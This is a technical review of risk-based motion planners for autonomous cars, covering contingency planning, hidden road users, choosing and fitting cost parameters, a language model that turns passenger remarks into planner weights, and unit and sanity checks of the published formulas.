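The 2,000 crossings are also too few to rule out a low collision rate. If ROPT collided in 0.3% of encounters with inattentive drivers, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 1,000 such encounters. The researchers didn't repeat the crossings with the constant-speed prediction, so the results don't show how much the priority rules helped.

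Each crossing involved only two cars. When four cars arrive at the four arms of a junction together, each has another on its right, so the rule requires all of them to wait. Puphal and colleagues left this deadlock to future work.

### Planning for several futures

The priority rules still produce only one predicted future for each driver. An earlier planner by Damerow and Eggert calculated risk for every combination of drivers who had or hadn't noticed each other, but ROPT keeps only the likely combination to save computation. So it can predict that the car from the left will yield or that it won't, but not both.

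In contingency planning, the planner computes a shared first stretch that is safe whatever the other driver does, followed by a separate branch for each possible future. In the example above, the ego vehicle can hold its speed for 2.3 seconds and still brake at 3 m/s² to stop before the crossing. By then, it should have seen whether the other car is braking.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, call this a proactive method, in contrast to a reactive one, which switches to a fallback only after detecting a problem. They argue that a planner should keep both branches even when one future looks unlikely, and give a 95% probability as an example of when it might treat the likelier future as certain.

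Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, combined this idea with a risk limit. Their planner minimises

cost of the shared stretch + Σ pᵢ × cost of branch i

where pᵢ is the probability of future i. The planner updates these probabilities with every new measurement, using Bayes' rule. Suppose yielding and not yielding start at 50% each, and the other car's measured position is four times as likely if it is yielding. The probability of yielding rises to 80%, and a second such measurement raises it to 94%. The shared stretch then leans towards the branch for a yielding driver, although the other branch remains available.

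The planner also rejects any plan whose risk exceeds 5% at any moment. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, which depends on the cars' masses and relative speed. For two cars of equal mass with a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the limit corresponds to a collision probability of 1%, before a discount for moments further in the future.

The researchers simulated a T-junction and a left turn at an intersection, each 100 times and with several other vehicles of unknown intent.

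| Planner | Distance covered, T-junction | Distance covered, left turn | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency planning | 91.3 m | 40.7 m | 0% |
| Same, without updated probabilities | 85.6 m | 37.7 m | 0% |
| One plan that is safe for every future | 83.2 m | 29.2 m | 0% |
| One plan for the most likely future | 96.6 m | 42.3 m | 3.9% and 3.5% |

Planning only for the most likely future was fastest, but it caused collisions. Contingency planning caused none and recovered most of the distance lost by the plan that was safe for every future. It did so by braking later and harder, and at the T-junction it came within 1.6 metres of other vehicles on average, compared with 2.1 metres for the more cautious plan.

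The simulated drivers always chose from intentions the planner knew about, so the test didn't include a driver who does something else. The collision rates are also odd because they aren't whole percentages, as rates from 100 runs should be.

The plan also depends on when the branches separate, which Mustafa and colleagues set to 2.4 seconds at the T-junction. Earlier separation makes the plan less cautious because it relies on the other drivers' intentions becoming clear sooner. With separation at 2 seconds or less, the planner sometimes found no plan within its risk limit and took the least risky one available.

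Computing time is also a problem, because the number of joint futures multiplies with each added car. Four cars with two options each have 16. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) tested this case in a simulated motorway overtaking manoeuvre. The ego vehicle overtook safely when its planner used several branching times, but didn't finish the manoeuvre when it used only one. With several branching times, the median computing time was 2.14 seconds per plan, which is far too slow for a car that has to replan several times a second.

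*CoPlanner* (2025) limits the number of futures it considers by using a generative model to produce joint movements for all the cars. It averages the cost over these futures with equal weights, so a dangerous future affects the plan only if the model generates it.

### Road users the car can't see

ROPT adds up collision rates only for the cars it has detected. If a parked van hides an approaching car from the vehicle at the stop line, ROPT leaves that car out and calculates a lower risk for pulling out, even though doing so is now more dangerous.

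One remedy is to simulate cars that might be hidden from the sensors. In *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2018) used a map to find the hidden parts of each lane. They filled these with thousands of imaginary cars at random positions and speeds, up to 12 metres per second, and projected each one forward 1.5 seconds at constant speed. The planner then chose an acceleration that kept the ego vehicle away from places where many imaginary cars ended up.

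The simulations covered left turns across traffic at 73 real intersection layouts from around Ann Arbor, Michigan, with 2,000 runs at each. Buildings stood 2 metres from the road. Adding imaginary cars to the planner reduced the median collision rate from 5.40% to 1.45%. The ride also became smoother, because the ego vehicle slowed before the intersection instead of braking hard when a car appeared.

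Collisions occurred in 1.45% of turns, which would be far too many on a real road, but the figure is useful only for comparison because the five other cars in each run never reacted to the ego vehicle. The method also uses the same assumed density of hidden cars for a deserted lane at night as for a busy street.

#### A learned map of hidden risk

In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to make the invented traffic more realistic. Their risk map adds two scores for each place. The first is high where many predicted paths pass, and the second where a predicted path comes close to the ego vehicle's path at the same moment.

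Recorded traffic contains few dangerous encounters with hidden cars, so the researchers generated more. They placed cars in hidden parts of the lanes and moved them with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into plausible movements. A further term steered these cars towards other vehicles while keeping them near the road. A neural network then learned to predict the risk scores from only the map and the visible area. Each prediction takes about 7 milliseconds.

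The planner multiplies the risk at each step by the square of the ego vehicle's speed. Halving the speed doubles the time spent in a risky stretch but cuts the cost of each moment to a quarter, so the total cost halves. This avoids the problem with MC-Risk, where a planner could lower its cost by speeding past a danger.

The test used 100 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in which a hidden road user interacted with the ego vehicle.

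| Planner | Average of the lowest TTC in each scene | Time steps with TTC below 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden areas | 3.59 s | 16.3 |
| Predicts paths of hidden cars | 4.32 s | 14.4 |
| Limits speed by where hidden cars could reach | 4.37 s | 10.6 |
| Risk map trained on recorded traffic only | 4.91 s | 10.0 |
| Risk map with generated scenarios | 7.72 s | 5.4 |

The generated scenarios clearly made a difference, but Jia and colleagues report no travel times, and a planner can raise TTC simply by driving slowly. Since the network learned from hidden cars set up to create conflicts, it may well be too cautious. The test was also open-loop, meaning the ego vehicle followed a recorded path at its own planned speed and the other road users couldn't respond to it.

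### Leaving out unimportant vehicles

Better predictions take more computation per car, so it helps to predict fewer cars. In a busy city, the sensors may detect 50 vehicles, most of which will never come near the ego vehicle.

Puphal, Wenzel and colleagues proposed calculating a rough risk for each vehicle and ignoring vehicles whose risk is below a threshold (*Importance Filtering with Risk Models for Complex Driving Situations*, 2023). The threshold has to be low because ignoring an important vehicle can cause a crash, while keeping an unimportant one only wastes computing time.

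They compared nine risk measures on about 500 synthetic intersection scenes with 30 to 100 vehicles. They recommend the trajectory distance as a compromise. It is the shortest distance between the paths two vehicles would cover in the next 12 seconds at their present speeds, regardless of when each vehicle would reach the closest point. This measure takes little computation and, when vehicles keep their speed, tends to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it. But a stationary vehicle has a path of zero length, so the filter could drop a car that is about to pull out of a side road.

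Nobody knows which vehicles in a scene are important, so the researchers used Honda's survival analysis as the reference. The comparison therefore measures agreement with survival analysis rather than safety. The Gaussian method agreed best, which is unsurprising because survival analysis uses the same overlap formula.

They also outlined a chain of three filters that would cut the number of vehicles considered from 50 to 15, with more elaborate planners handling only the most important few. ROPT would then compute 70% fewer overlap scores, but they haven't tested the chain with a planner.

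*Introducing Risk Shadowing For Decisive and Comfortable Behavior Planning* (Puphal and Eggert, 2023) describes a planner that ignores a car if another vehicle blocks its way. In the main example, a fast car approaches an intersection, but a truck is already crossing between it and the ego vehicle. The planner predicts where each pair of vehicles would collide at constant speed and assumes that no vehicle gets past its first collision point. The stretch of road the fast car can reach therefore ends at the truck and doesn't overlap with the stretch the ego vehicle can reach, so the planner ignores the car.

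In simulation, the ego vehicle crossed at a steady speed with the filter. Without it, the vehicle accelerated for 3 seconds to get away from the fast car and then braked for 5 seconds.

A sensible human driver would see the scene this way, but the method assumes constant speed at the kind of junction where that prediction is weakest. If the truck speeds up and clears the way, the fast car can get through. The filter has removed that car completely, so the planner calculates no risk from it until a later cycle brings it back. Puphal and Eggert suggest adding safety margins to the reachable stretches but have not yet tested this.

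## How the parameters are set

Engineers choose about twenty parameters in ROPT, which together determine whether the car at the stop line waits or goes. They can measure some of them on the car and estimate others from prediction errors or accident records. The rest are judgements about how much risk is acceptable in exchange for time or comfort. The table groups the parameters by the most suitable kind of source for each.

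| Best source | Parameter | Unit | Value in the papers | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement | Largest lateral acceleration | m/s² | None | Faster driving in bends |
| | Limits on acceleration and braking | m/s² | None | Harder changes of speed |
| | Masses of the cars | kg | None | Higher severity for every crash |
| | Lag before full braking and full engine acceleration | s | 0.4 and 0.8 | Gentler but later reactions |
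| Sensor and prediction errors | Present position uncertainty, σ₀ | m | 0.67 along the path | Lower score for a direct hit, higher for a near miss |
| | Growth of that uncertainty, c | none | 0.1 | The same, but mainly for distant moments |
| | Uncertainty of lateral acceleration | m/s² | None | Earlier slowing before bends |
| | Escape rate, λ₀ | 1/s | None for ROPT, 0.25 in Müller's thesis | Less weight for distant harm and benefit |
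| Accident data | Speed at half the greatest damage, β | m/s | None | Lower severity for slow crashes |
| | Steepness of the damage curve, k | s/m | None | Sharper divide between mild and severe crashes |
| | Greatest damage, D_max | € | None | More caution |
| | Fixed damage, D₀ | J | None | More caution about light contact |
| Judgement | Travel reward, b_t | €/km | 0.10 to 10 | Smaller gaps accepted |
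| | Desired speed, v_d | m/s | 8.5 and 10 in tests | Faster driving |
| | Weight on desired speed, b_d (size) | €/km | None | Speed closer to v_d |
| | Weight on acceleration, b_c | € per m/s | None | Fewer changes of speed |
| | Weight on jerk, b_j | € per m/s² | None | Smoother changes of speed |
| | Time step | s | 0.05 | Less computation, lower collision rates |
| | Horizon | s | 10 | Later dangers included, more computation |

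The values for σ₀ and c come from the Lankershim Boulevard study rather than the ROPT papers. The 2019 version also has parameters for its priority rules and its rule against switching plans, and Puphal and colleagues don't give values for those either. Other researchers can therefore implement the method from the papers but can't reproduce its exact driving behaviour.

### Where the values came from

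According to Puphal's thesis, the parameters of the risk calculation come from recorded encounters between cars and from average variations in how cars move. The papers show this only in part. For example, the value of 0.67 metres for σ₀ follows from the length of an average vehicle, not from measured sensor error.

The study that Puphal and colleagues cite for the S-shaped damage curve covers head injuries to pedestrians and cyclists hit by cars, not injuries in crashes between cars. Even if those crashes follow the same kind of curve, its midpoint would be different, because a belted occupant survives impacts that would kill a pedestrian. The 2019 paper gives no price per joule for its energy formula.

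Eggert and Puphal set the escape rate by hand for their crash comparison. In the 2019 crossing tests, Puphal and colleagues gave the other car a higher escape rate than the ego vehicle, which shortened the other car's effective horizon and made it plan more aggressively. They attribute the closest passes in the test to this.

The weights for time and comfort are set by judgement in all of these studies. In 2018 the researchers varied the travel reward by a factor of 100 to see its effect, not to find the right value. For the Risk Maps test car, Puphal and colleagues tuned the weights for risk, travel and comfort so that the advice stayed stable despite noise from the cameras and the satellite receiver. They also had to add a bonus for changing lanes, because the other terms did too little to favour leaving a lane that was about to end. Weights tuned this way reflect sensor noise as well as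 the relative importance of risk, travel and comfort, so they may be wrong for a car with better sensors.

### What driving data can't determine

Suppose a crash costs 10,000 euros and travel earns 1 euro per kilometre. If engineers double both, along with the comfort weights, every plan's cost doubles and the same plan still has the lowest cost. Engineers can therefore infer only the ratios between the amounts from recorded choices. To express the amounts in euros, they have to take one from another source, such as a repair bill or the value of an hour's travel time.

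A few of ROPT's settings are fixed amounts and would have to change by the same factor. These are the cost threshold that ends the search, the absolute margin in the rule against switching plans, and the penalties for exceeding the vehicle's limits.

Severity is also hard to separate from the collision rate. As long as accidents are unlikely, halving every collision rate and doubling every damage value leaves the integral risk almost unchanged. A badly scaled collision score can therefore still produce sensible driving, so sensible driving is no evidence that the score is a real probability.

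The two speed terms overlap too. Below the desired speed, each extra metre per second increases the travel reward and reduces the penalty for driving too slowly. Data from a driver who never exceeds the desired speed can therefore identify only the sum b_t + |b_d|.

#### Escape rate or growing uncertainty

The escape rate and the growth of the ellipses both reduce the weight of a distant collision. Suppose the planner predicts that two cars, each travelling at 10 metres per second, will be in the same place when their lanes merge.

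The table shows the weight of such a collision relative to one predicted 3 seconds ahead. The middle column uses the values of σ₀ and c given above and an escape rate of 0.25 per second. The last column uses no growth and an escape rate of 0.45 per second.

| Collision predicted after | Growing ellipses, escape rate 0.25 | Constant ellipses, escape rate 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 s | 0.61 | 0.64 |
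| 5 s | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 6 s | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The two settings differ by less than 5%, and a change in severity can offset the difference in their overall level. Human drivers are far too inconsistent for anyone to tell the two settings apart from the drivers' choices in such a scene.

Near misses provide more information for setting the parameters. If one car will be 10 metres behind the other after 5 seconds, the growing ellipses still give 46% of the score for a direct hit, while the constant ellipses give practically zero. But near misses don't help if the condition the parameters must meet is too loose. In Eggert and Puphal's crash comparison, the survival measure only had to peak above 0.5. Either a lower escape rate or a collision rate that falls more slowly with distance raises that peak, so many pairs of values meet the condition.

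Measuring the growth directly would be better. Engineers can predict each recorded car's position from its speed at one moment, compare the prediction with the car's position a few seconds later, and set c to match the errors. They could then hold c fixed and fit the escape rate to drivers' choices. Part of the overlap would remain, because unexpected braking adds to the measured error and also counts as an escape.

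### Inferring weights from a driver's actions

Maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit such weights, selects the values that make the recorded actions most probable. In *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, Jensen, Luster and colleagues applied it to six engineering students in a driving simulator. The students drove 4.8 kilometres at night, using only their weaker hand, and had to avoid four tyres lying in their lane just after bends. There was no other traffic, and they were told to keep to the lane and hold a speed of 20 metres per second.

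The model assumes that a driver imagines holding an action u, a combination of acceleration and turning rate, for a short preview time. This would bring the car to a new state x′. The probability that the driver chooses u is

P(u) = exp(−risk(x′) − cost(u)) / Σ exp(−risk(x′ⱼ) − cost(uⱼ))

where the sum runs over all available actions uⱼ. Risk and cost are

risk = A × d² + B × exp(−r²/0.3²) + C × (v − 20)²

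cost = D × acceleration² + E × turning rate²

Here d is the distance from the centre line and r is the distance to the next tyre, both in metres, and v is the speed. The driver is more likely to choose an action that leads to a safer state with less effort, but doesn't always choose the best one.

Because of this randomness, the overall scale of the weights affects the choice of action, which it doesn't in ROPT. If one action's total is 1 lower than another's, the driver is 2.7 times as likely to choose it. Doubling all the weights raises this to 7.4 times. The scale therefore measures how consistently a driver picks the better action, but it still doesn't give the weights a value in euros.

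Fitting the five weights is easy because each one multiplies a number fixed by the recording. The logarithm of P(u) is a linear function of the weights minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The second term is convex, so the logarithm of P(u) is concave and any local maximum of the likelihood is also the global maximum. A standard solver can therefore find the best weights from any starting point, whereas ROPT's search for a manoeuvre can stop at a local optimum. This argument holds only for a fixed preview time, so Jensen and colleagues repeated the fit for 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 seconds.

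They fitted the model separately to each of 76 encounters with a tyre:

| Weight | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| A, distance from the centre line | 0.54 | 0.25 to 0.94 |
| B, closeness to the tyre | 16.3 | 0 to 110.9 |
| C, difference from 20 m/s | 0.000 | 0 to 0.025 |
| D, acceleration | 1.4 | 0 to 11.8 |
| E, turning rate | 40.8 | 14.2 to 99.5 |

The tyre weight, B, varies enormously. The tyre term is close to zero beyond about half a metre, so B affects the fit only at the few moments when an available action would take the car almost over the tyre. Each drive has only four encounters from which to estimate it. The best preview time was 1.2 seconds in 94.7% of the fits, but this was the longest time tried, so the true value may well be longer. Kolekar and colleagues found a look-ahead time of 3.5 seconds for their driver.

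The researchers tested the model by fitting it to each driver's path around the first two tyres and predicting the path around the last two. After 20 seconds, the median distance between the predicted position and the line the driver had followed was 0.76 metres, and the largest was 1.48 metres. These distances are limited evidence of accuracy, because the lane was only 3 metres wide and any car that stayed in it would have been close to that line. The measure also doesn't include how far the predicted position was ahead of or behind the car. After 20 seconds, the predicted speed was wrong by an average of 2.5 metres per second.

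That is a serious weakness for ROPT, which plans only speed. The near-zero values of C suggest that the students largely ignored the instruction to hold 20 metres per second, and the model has no other term to explain the speed they chose. The model also allows no braking harder than 1 m/s², so it couldn't represent a driver who brakes firmly for a car in a junction. The convexity proof would apply to any planner whose cost is a weighted sum, but it wouldn't cover all of ROPT's parameters. The escape rate and the ellipse sizes appear inside exponentials, so fitting them could again produce several local peaks.

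#### Learning from recorded traffic

Traffic recordings offer far more drivers. In *Hierarchical Learned Risk-Aware Planning Framework for Human Driving Modeling*, Ludlow, Lyu and Dolan (2024) used recordings of about 4,500 cars on two American motorways, totalling more than 80 hours of driving. They calculated the value of a risk field at each car's position at each moment, then averaged the values by lane and by speed relative to the rest of the lane.

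In all five lanes, risk was lowest for cars travelling at the lane's average speed. In the slowest lane, for example, risk rose from 0.40 at the average speed to 0.42 at one standard deviation below it. The planner adds these differences to the cost of changing lanes, so it tends to choose a lane whose average speed is close to the car's.

These numbers measure the risk drivers were exposed to, which isn't necessarily what they were trying to reduce. The two outermost lanes had the lowest average risk, perhaps simply because they have traffic on only one side. Ludlow and colleagues also let the user set the highest acceptable risk, so the recordings didn't determine how cautious the driver should be.

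### Personalised Risk Maps

In the 2024 version of Risk Maps, Puphal and colleagues at Honda used a single parameter for each driver, the risk factor α, for a warning system. It sets the largest position uncertainty that the program assumes along each car's path. α is 1 for a defensive driver, 0.5 for a normal driver and 0.04 for a confident driver.

The program plans the current scene twice, once with the defensive value and once with the confident one. It then compares the driver's actual acceleration a with the two planned accelerations:

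α = α_conf + (α_def − α_conf) × (a − a_conf) / (a_def − a_conf)

Suppose the confident plan accelerates at 1 m/s², the defensive plan brakes at 2 m/s², and the driver brakes at 0.5 m/s². The driver is halfway between the plans, so α is 0.52, almost exactly the value for a normal driver. The actual program adjusts this linear relationship with sigmoid functions, because acceleration doesn't change evenly with α. When no other car is near, the two plans are the same and the formula would divide by zero, so the program uses the α of a normal driver.

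In simulated car-following and intersection scenes, the estimates fluctuated but were roughly accurate on average. The averages were 0.95 for the defensive driver, 0.48 for the normal driver and 0.13 for the confident driver.

To decide whether to warn the driver, the program calculates the integral risk of continuing at the present speed, using the driver's own α. It multiplies this risk by a second driver-specific number (4 for defensive drivers, 1 for normal and 0.01 for confident) and warns if the product exceeds 0.001. The comparison system treated every driver as normal.

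| Simulated driver | System without personalisation | Personalised system |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Misses a warning the driver wants | Warns |
| Normal | No warning | No warning |
| Confident | Gives a warning the driver doesn't want | No warning |

Puphal and colleagues show this pattern in one following scene and one intersection scene per driver type, and give no overall error rate. The simulated drivers were copies of the Risk Maps planner with α set to one of the three values, so the program was identifying behaviour generated by its own planner. The researchers acknowledge this and say a study with real drivers is still needed.

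The hand-set multipliers may explain much of the result. Even with the same calculated risk, the confident driver's warning threshold is 400 times as high as the defensive driver's. The test changed α and the multiplier together, so it doesn't show how much the estimate of α contributed.

Applying the method to real drivers would raise another difficulty, because it attributes every difference in acceleration to how uncertain the driver is about other cars. Someone who is late for work also leaves smaller gaps, and ROPT would represent that person with a higher travel reward and the same uncertainty. A single acceleration isn't enough to tell a higher travel reward from lower uncertainty. The difference matters for a warning, since a hurried driver may be just as unsure about the other car as anyone else.

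Honda's human-based risk model, also from 2024, combines driver types like these with the driver's perception, such as whether the driver has overlooked another car, so warnings can be based on the driver's mistakes as well as their preferences.

### Letting a language model adjust the weights

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) uses a large language model to translate passengers' remarks, such as that they feel sick, into cost weights. Most passengers can make such a remark, but few could put a price on avoiding a jolt. The planner averages random control sequences, and its cost function has six adjustable weights, for keeping to the lane, matching a target speed, steering angle, steering rate, acceleration and collision probability.

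The language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives a description of the scene, the passenger's request, the current weights and some rules of thumb. It gives each weight a whole number from 1 to 10 and may also change the target speed. The program divides each number by the average of all six and multiplies the result by the corresponding nominal weight, which the researchers tuned by hand. Only the ratios between the numbers therefore affect the weights, and if all six numbers are equal, the car drives with the nominal weights.

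One other penalty, which the language model cannot change, adds a very large fixed cost to any sequence in which the collision probability exceeds 5%.

The table shows the weights that result from two requests and two scene descriptions.

| Input | Target speed (m/s) | Speed weight | Collision weight | Collision weight ÷ speed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal weights | – | 2.2 | 100 | 45 |
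| "I'm feeling dizzy." | 10 | 1.9 | 86 | 45 |
| "We are very late, please be quick." | 20 | 4.6 | 115 | 25 |
| Safety comes before progress | 10 | 1.2 | 150 | 121 |
| The car has joined the lane safely | 10 | 3.1 | 100 | 32 |

The late passenger gets a higher collision weight than the dizzy one, but its ratio to the speed weight is only a little over half as large. In a simulated merge, the two requests made little difference to progress because the surrounding traffic limited the car's speed. The car averaged 3.5 metres per second and took 10.0 seconds to merge for the late passenger, compared with 3.3 metres per second and 10.2 seconds for the dizzy one.

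Before the new weights take effect, the passenger reads a plain-language description of the planned change and can accept or correct it. This catches misunderstandings about what the passenger wants, but is a weaker check on safety because the same language model writes the description. The late passenger reads that the car will still be cautious about safety, but cannot tell how far the balance has shifted.

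The fixed penalty was also a weak safeguard. In a ramp merge with a driver who would not give way, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues applied the weights from the last row of the table before the car had joined the lane, and the car collided. They attribute this to the description, which wrongly ruled out any immediate risk of collision. The collision weight was still at its nominal value, but the speed weight had been raised by 40% and the acceleration penalty lowered by 40%.

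A large penalty also differs from a ban. If every sampled sequence has a collision probability above 5%, the penalty adds the same amount to each and no longer affects the choice. The car then needs an emergency manoeuvre, which this planner doesn't have, whereas ROPT would at least score its fixed braking profile. A passenger could reasonably adjust ROPT's comfort weights, but the travel reward would need an upper limit, since raising it has the same effect as lowering every severity.

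### Copying drivers' mistakes

Methods that learn from drivers assume that drivers' actions reflect their preferences. But a driver who pulls out into a small gap may value time highly or may have misjudged how fast the other car was approaching, and the recorded action is the same in either case.

The earlier example with two plans for one gap shows how this can distort a fitted weight. With the correct risk, pulling out is the cheaper plan only if travel is worth more than about 2.50 euros per kilometre. A driver who believes the risk is half as high will pull out if travel is worth more than 1.50 euros per kilometre. If engineers fit ROPT to this driver using the correct risk, they get a travel reward of at least 2.50 euros per kilometre. The planner then applies the inflated reward everywhere, including on roads where the driver judges the risk correctly.

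In two of the simulator study's 19 drives, the student hit a tyre. Jensen and colleagues left these drives out of the prediction test but included them in the 76 fits behind the table of weights. Maximum likelihood fitting does not account for the collision being a mistake. It finds the weights that best explain the steering that led to the collision, which could include a low weight on avoiding tyres.

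Data from more drivers would average out individual mistakes but not the errors most people share, such as following too closely on motorways. Bad habits rarely cause a crash, so ordinary recordings contain little data that would correct them.

Personalised warnings are especially vulnerable to this problem. Puphal and colleagues assume that confident drivers keep short distances because they are good at predicting other cars. If that is true, fewer warnings will spare them some annoyance. But some drivers are confident because they underestimate the danger, and the system would warn them least. The researchers also suggest the opposite use, in which the system slowly shifts α over many drives to guide a confident driver towards normal driving.

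Copying human drivers' mistakes is useful for some purposes. Ludlow and colleagues built their model to simulate human drivers in tests of automated vehicles, and a simulated driver who never misjudges a gap would make the test too easy. A planner should also allow for human error when it predicts how other cars will move.

For the ego vehicle's own cost function, it is safer to learn from drivers only how much they dislike braking, jolts and delay, because they are the authority on those preferences. Severities can come from accident records, and position uncertainty from measured prediction errors. Engineers would then fit the comfort weights to drivers' behaviour in scenes with little danger, where a misjudged risk can't distort them. The travel reward is harder to fit, because drivers show how they trade time against danger only when there is some danger. Engineers could instead take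 it from studies of what people pay to save travel time.

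## Checking that the parameters make sense

A planner with a wrong parameter can still drive sensibly, because one error may cancel another, so engineers can't rely on watching the car to check the parameters. They can find some mistakes with a calculator before running the planner, and others by varying a parameter in simulation. Some mistakes show up only when engineers compare the predictions with recorded traffic.

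### Units, signs and limits

The easiest check is to put numbers into each formula and see whether the result has the right unit and changes in the right direction. Three formulas in the ROPT papers fail this check as printed. The table shows their results for invented values from earlier examples: a bend with a radius of 10 metres, a damage curve with a midpoint of 15 metres per second and a steepness of 0.5, and a discount for yielding cars with a midpoint of 3 seconds and a slope of 2.

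| Printed formula | Test case | Result as printed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral acceleration: √(κ × v) | 10 m/s in the bend | 1.0, in no unit of acceleration | 10 m/s² |
| Severity: D_max / (1 + exp(k(Δv − β))) | Crash at 30 m/s | 0.06% of D_max | 99.9% of D_max |
| Discount: 1 − 1/(1 + exp(k(s − s_m))) | Collision 1 second ahead | 2% of its weight | 98% of its weight |

The printed formula takes the square root of curvature times speed. That product is in 1/s, so its square root can't be in m/s². With this formula, the ego vehicle would reach a grip limit of 5 m/s² only at 250 m/s, so the planner would never slow down for the bend.

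The other two formulas work as printed if the slope constant is negative. But Puphal and colleagues call k the "damage increase factor", which suggests a positive number. The sign also affects how to read the 2019 paper's discount, which has a higher slope for crossing cars than for cars behind. The discount drops more sharply for crossing cars if the slope is positive and the formula has a sign error, but more gently if the slope is negative, because a higher value is then closer to zero.

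In their study of Lankershim Boulevard, Puphal and colleagues give the escape rate as 3 seconds, but a rate should be expressed "per second". If they mean an average of 3 seconds between escapes, the rate is 0.33 per second, and a collision 5 seconds ahead keeps 19% of its weight. If they mean 3 escapes per second, it keeps less than a millionth. Only the first reading makes sense, because they chose the value so that the calculation would include cars up to 5 seconds away.

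These mistakes are probably only in the printed papers, because the simulated cars did slow down for bends and give way. But anyone who programs ROPT from the papers would copy the mistakes.

Checking units can also reveal errors that don't show in the car's behaviour. The 2019 version leaves out the price per joule. If a program therefore counts one joule as one euro by default, without anyone choosing that price, a crash between two 1,500-kilogram cars costs 37,500 euros at a relative speed of 10 metres per second and 150,000 euros at 20. Both amounts look plausible, so the car might still drive normally.

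#### Cases with a known answer

Engineers can also test a formula in an extreme case where they know the answer. On a straight road, for example, the risk of losing grip in a bend should be zero. ROPT's curve score never reaches zero because it is the tail of a bell curve. With a grip limit of 5 m/s² and an uncertainty σ of 1 m/s², the score on a straight road is 0.0000015.

Even this small probability can produce a large charge. Dividing it by a time step of 0.05 seconds gives 0.00003 events per second. If each event costs 10,000 euros, the charge is 30 cents per second, or 30 euros per kilometre at 10 metres per second. That is three times the highest travel reward in the 2018 simulations. Halving σ reduces the charge to almost nothing.

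The same values also fail in the bend itself. At 4 metres per second, the lateral acceleration is only 1.6 m/s², and the score is 0.001. Over the 3.9 seconds it takes to drive a quarter circle at this speed, the score adds up to a 9% chance of losing grip, yet ordinary drivers take this kind of bend at this speed every day. A σ of 1 m/s² is therefore far too large, even though the score rises with speed as it should.

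### Halving the time step

A planner's choices shouldn't depend on the length of its time step. Eggert and Puphal multiply an event rate by the step length, so a shorter step has a smaller event probability. ROPT instead calculates the event rate by dividing the collision score by a time interval Δt. The score doesn't shrink with Δt, so if a program uses the time step as Δt, halving the step doubles the event rate.

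This can change the decision at the stop line. In the earlier example with two plans for one gap, pulling out now had a collision rate of 0.00001 per second. Suppose this rate came from a program with a time step of 0.05 seconds.

| Time step | Collision rate per second | Risk of going now | Travel reward above which the car goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.000005 | 1.6 cents | 1.50 €/km |
| 0.05 s | 0.00001 | 3.25 cents | 2.50 €/km |
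| 0.025 s | 0.00002 | 6.5 cents | 4.50 €/km |

With a travel reward of 3 euros per kilometre, the car would pull out at the first two settings and wait at the third, although the traffic is the same.

The 2018 paper allows a better reading, because it uses Δt for the interval of the collision score and Δs for the prediction step, and doesn't say that the two are equal. If a program keeps Δt fixed and shortens only Δs, the integral risk converges to a single value. But Δt then becomes a tuning parameter that scales every accident rate, and engineers have to report it with the others.

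The growth of the position uncertainty passes the test because it doesn't depend on the number of time steps. With c = 0.1, the standard deviation for a car at 10 metres per second grows by 5 metres in 5 seconds, whether the program takes 50 steps or 100. If a programmer mistakenly squared each step's increase, added the squares and took the root of the sum, the growth would be 0.71 metres with 50 steps and 0.5 metres with 100, so running the program with both step counts would expose the mistake.

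A similar test is to change the unit of length. If a program stores distances in centimetres instead of metres, the collision score becomes 10,000 times smaller and the curve score 100 times smaller, because both are densities rather than probabilities. The weight of a tight gap relative to a fast bend therefore falls by a factor of 100. A planner that used probabilities would choose the same plan in either unit.

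### The crash rate implied by the travel reward

Once the formulas are consistent, engineers can check what the prices imply. A planner that minimises risk minus benefit accepts extra danger until the expected damage equals the value of the distance gained:

extra crash probability per kilometre gained = travel reward / cost of a crash

A kilometre gained is an extra kilometre that the car covers within the planned time, compared with the slower plan. In the stop-line example, pulling out now gains 50 metres over waiting. The table uses an illustrative figure of 100,000 euros per crash and leaves out comfort.

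| Travel reward | Extra crashes accepted | Highest accepted chance of a crash for gaining 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 €/km | 1 per 1,000,000 km gained | 1 in 20 million |
| 1 €/km | 1 per 100,000 km gained | 1 in 2 million |
| 10 €/km | 1 per 10,000 km gained | 1 in 200,000 |

Puphal and colleagues tested this whole range but did not publish their damage values, so readers cannot calculate the crash rate their settings implied.

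#### Comparison with official figures

NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency, reports in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) that 39,254 people died on American roads that year, or 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles. Vehicles therefore travelled about 5.3 trillion kilometres. The US National Safety Council (NSC) lists 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2024, or about 2 vehicles per million kilometres driven. Including NSC's estimate of unreported crashes raises the rate to 4.4. For German roads, Puphal and colleagues cite a range of 0.1 to 5 accidents per million kilometres.

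A travel reward of 10 euros per kilometre allows 100 crashes per million kilometres gained. The American police-reported rate is about a fiftieth of that, but it counts kilometres driven. Suppose a car makes one merge per kilometre and gains 50 metres each time. At 10 euros per kilometre, it could have up to 5 extra crashes per million kilometres driven, which is more than twice the police-reported rate, from merging alone. At 1 euro the limit is 0.5 crashes, and at 0.10 euros it is 0.05. The actual number would be lower, because most of the gaps the car takes would be safer than the worst one it would accept.

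A cost of 100,000 euros per crash is not obviously too low. There were about 157 police-reported crashes for every death, so attributing the whole cost to deaths would value each death at 15.7 million euros. But the cost varies a lot between crashes. If a crash costs only 10,000 euros, the planner allows ten times as many crashes for the same distance.

#### The effect of the escape rate

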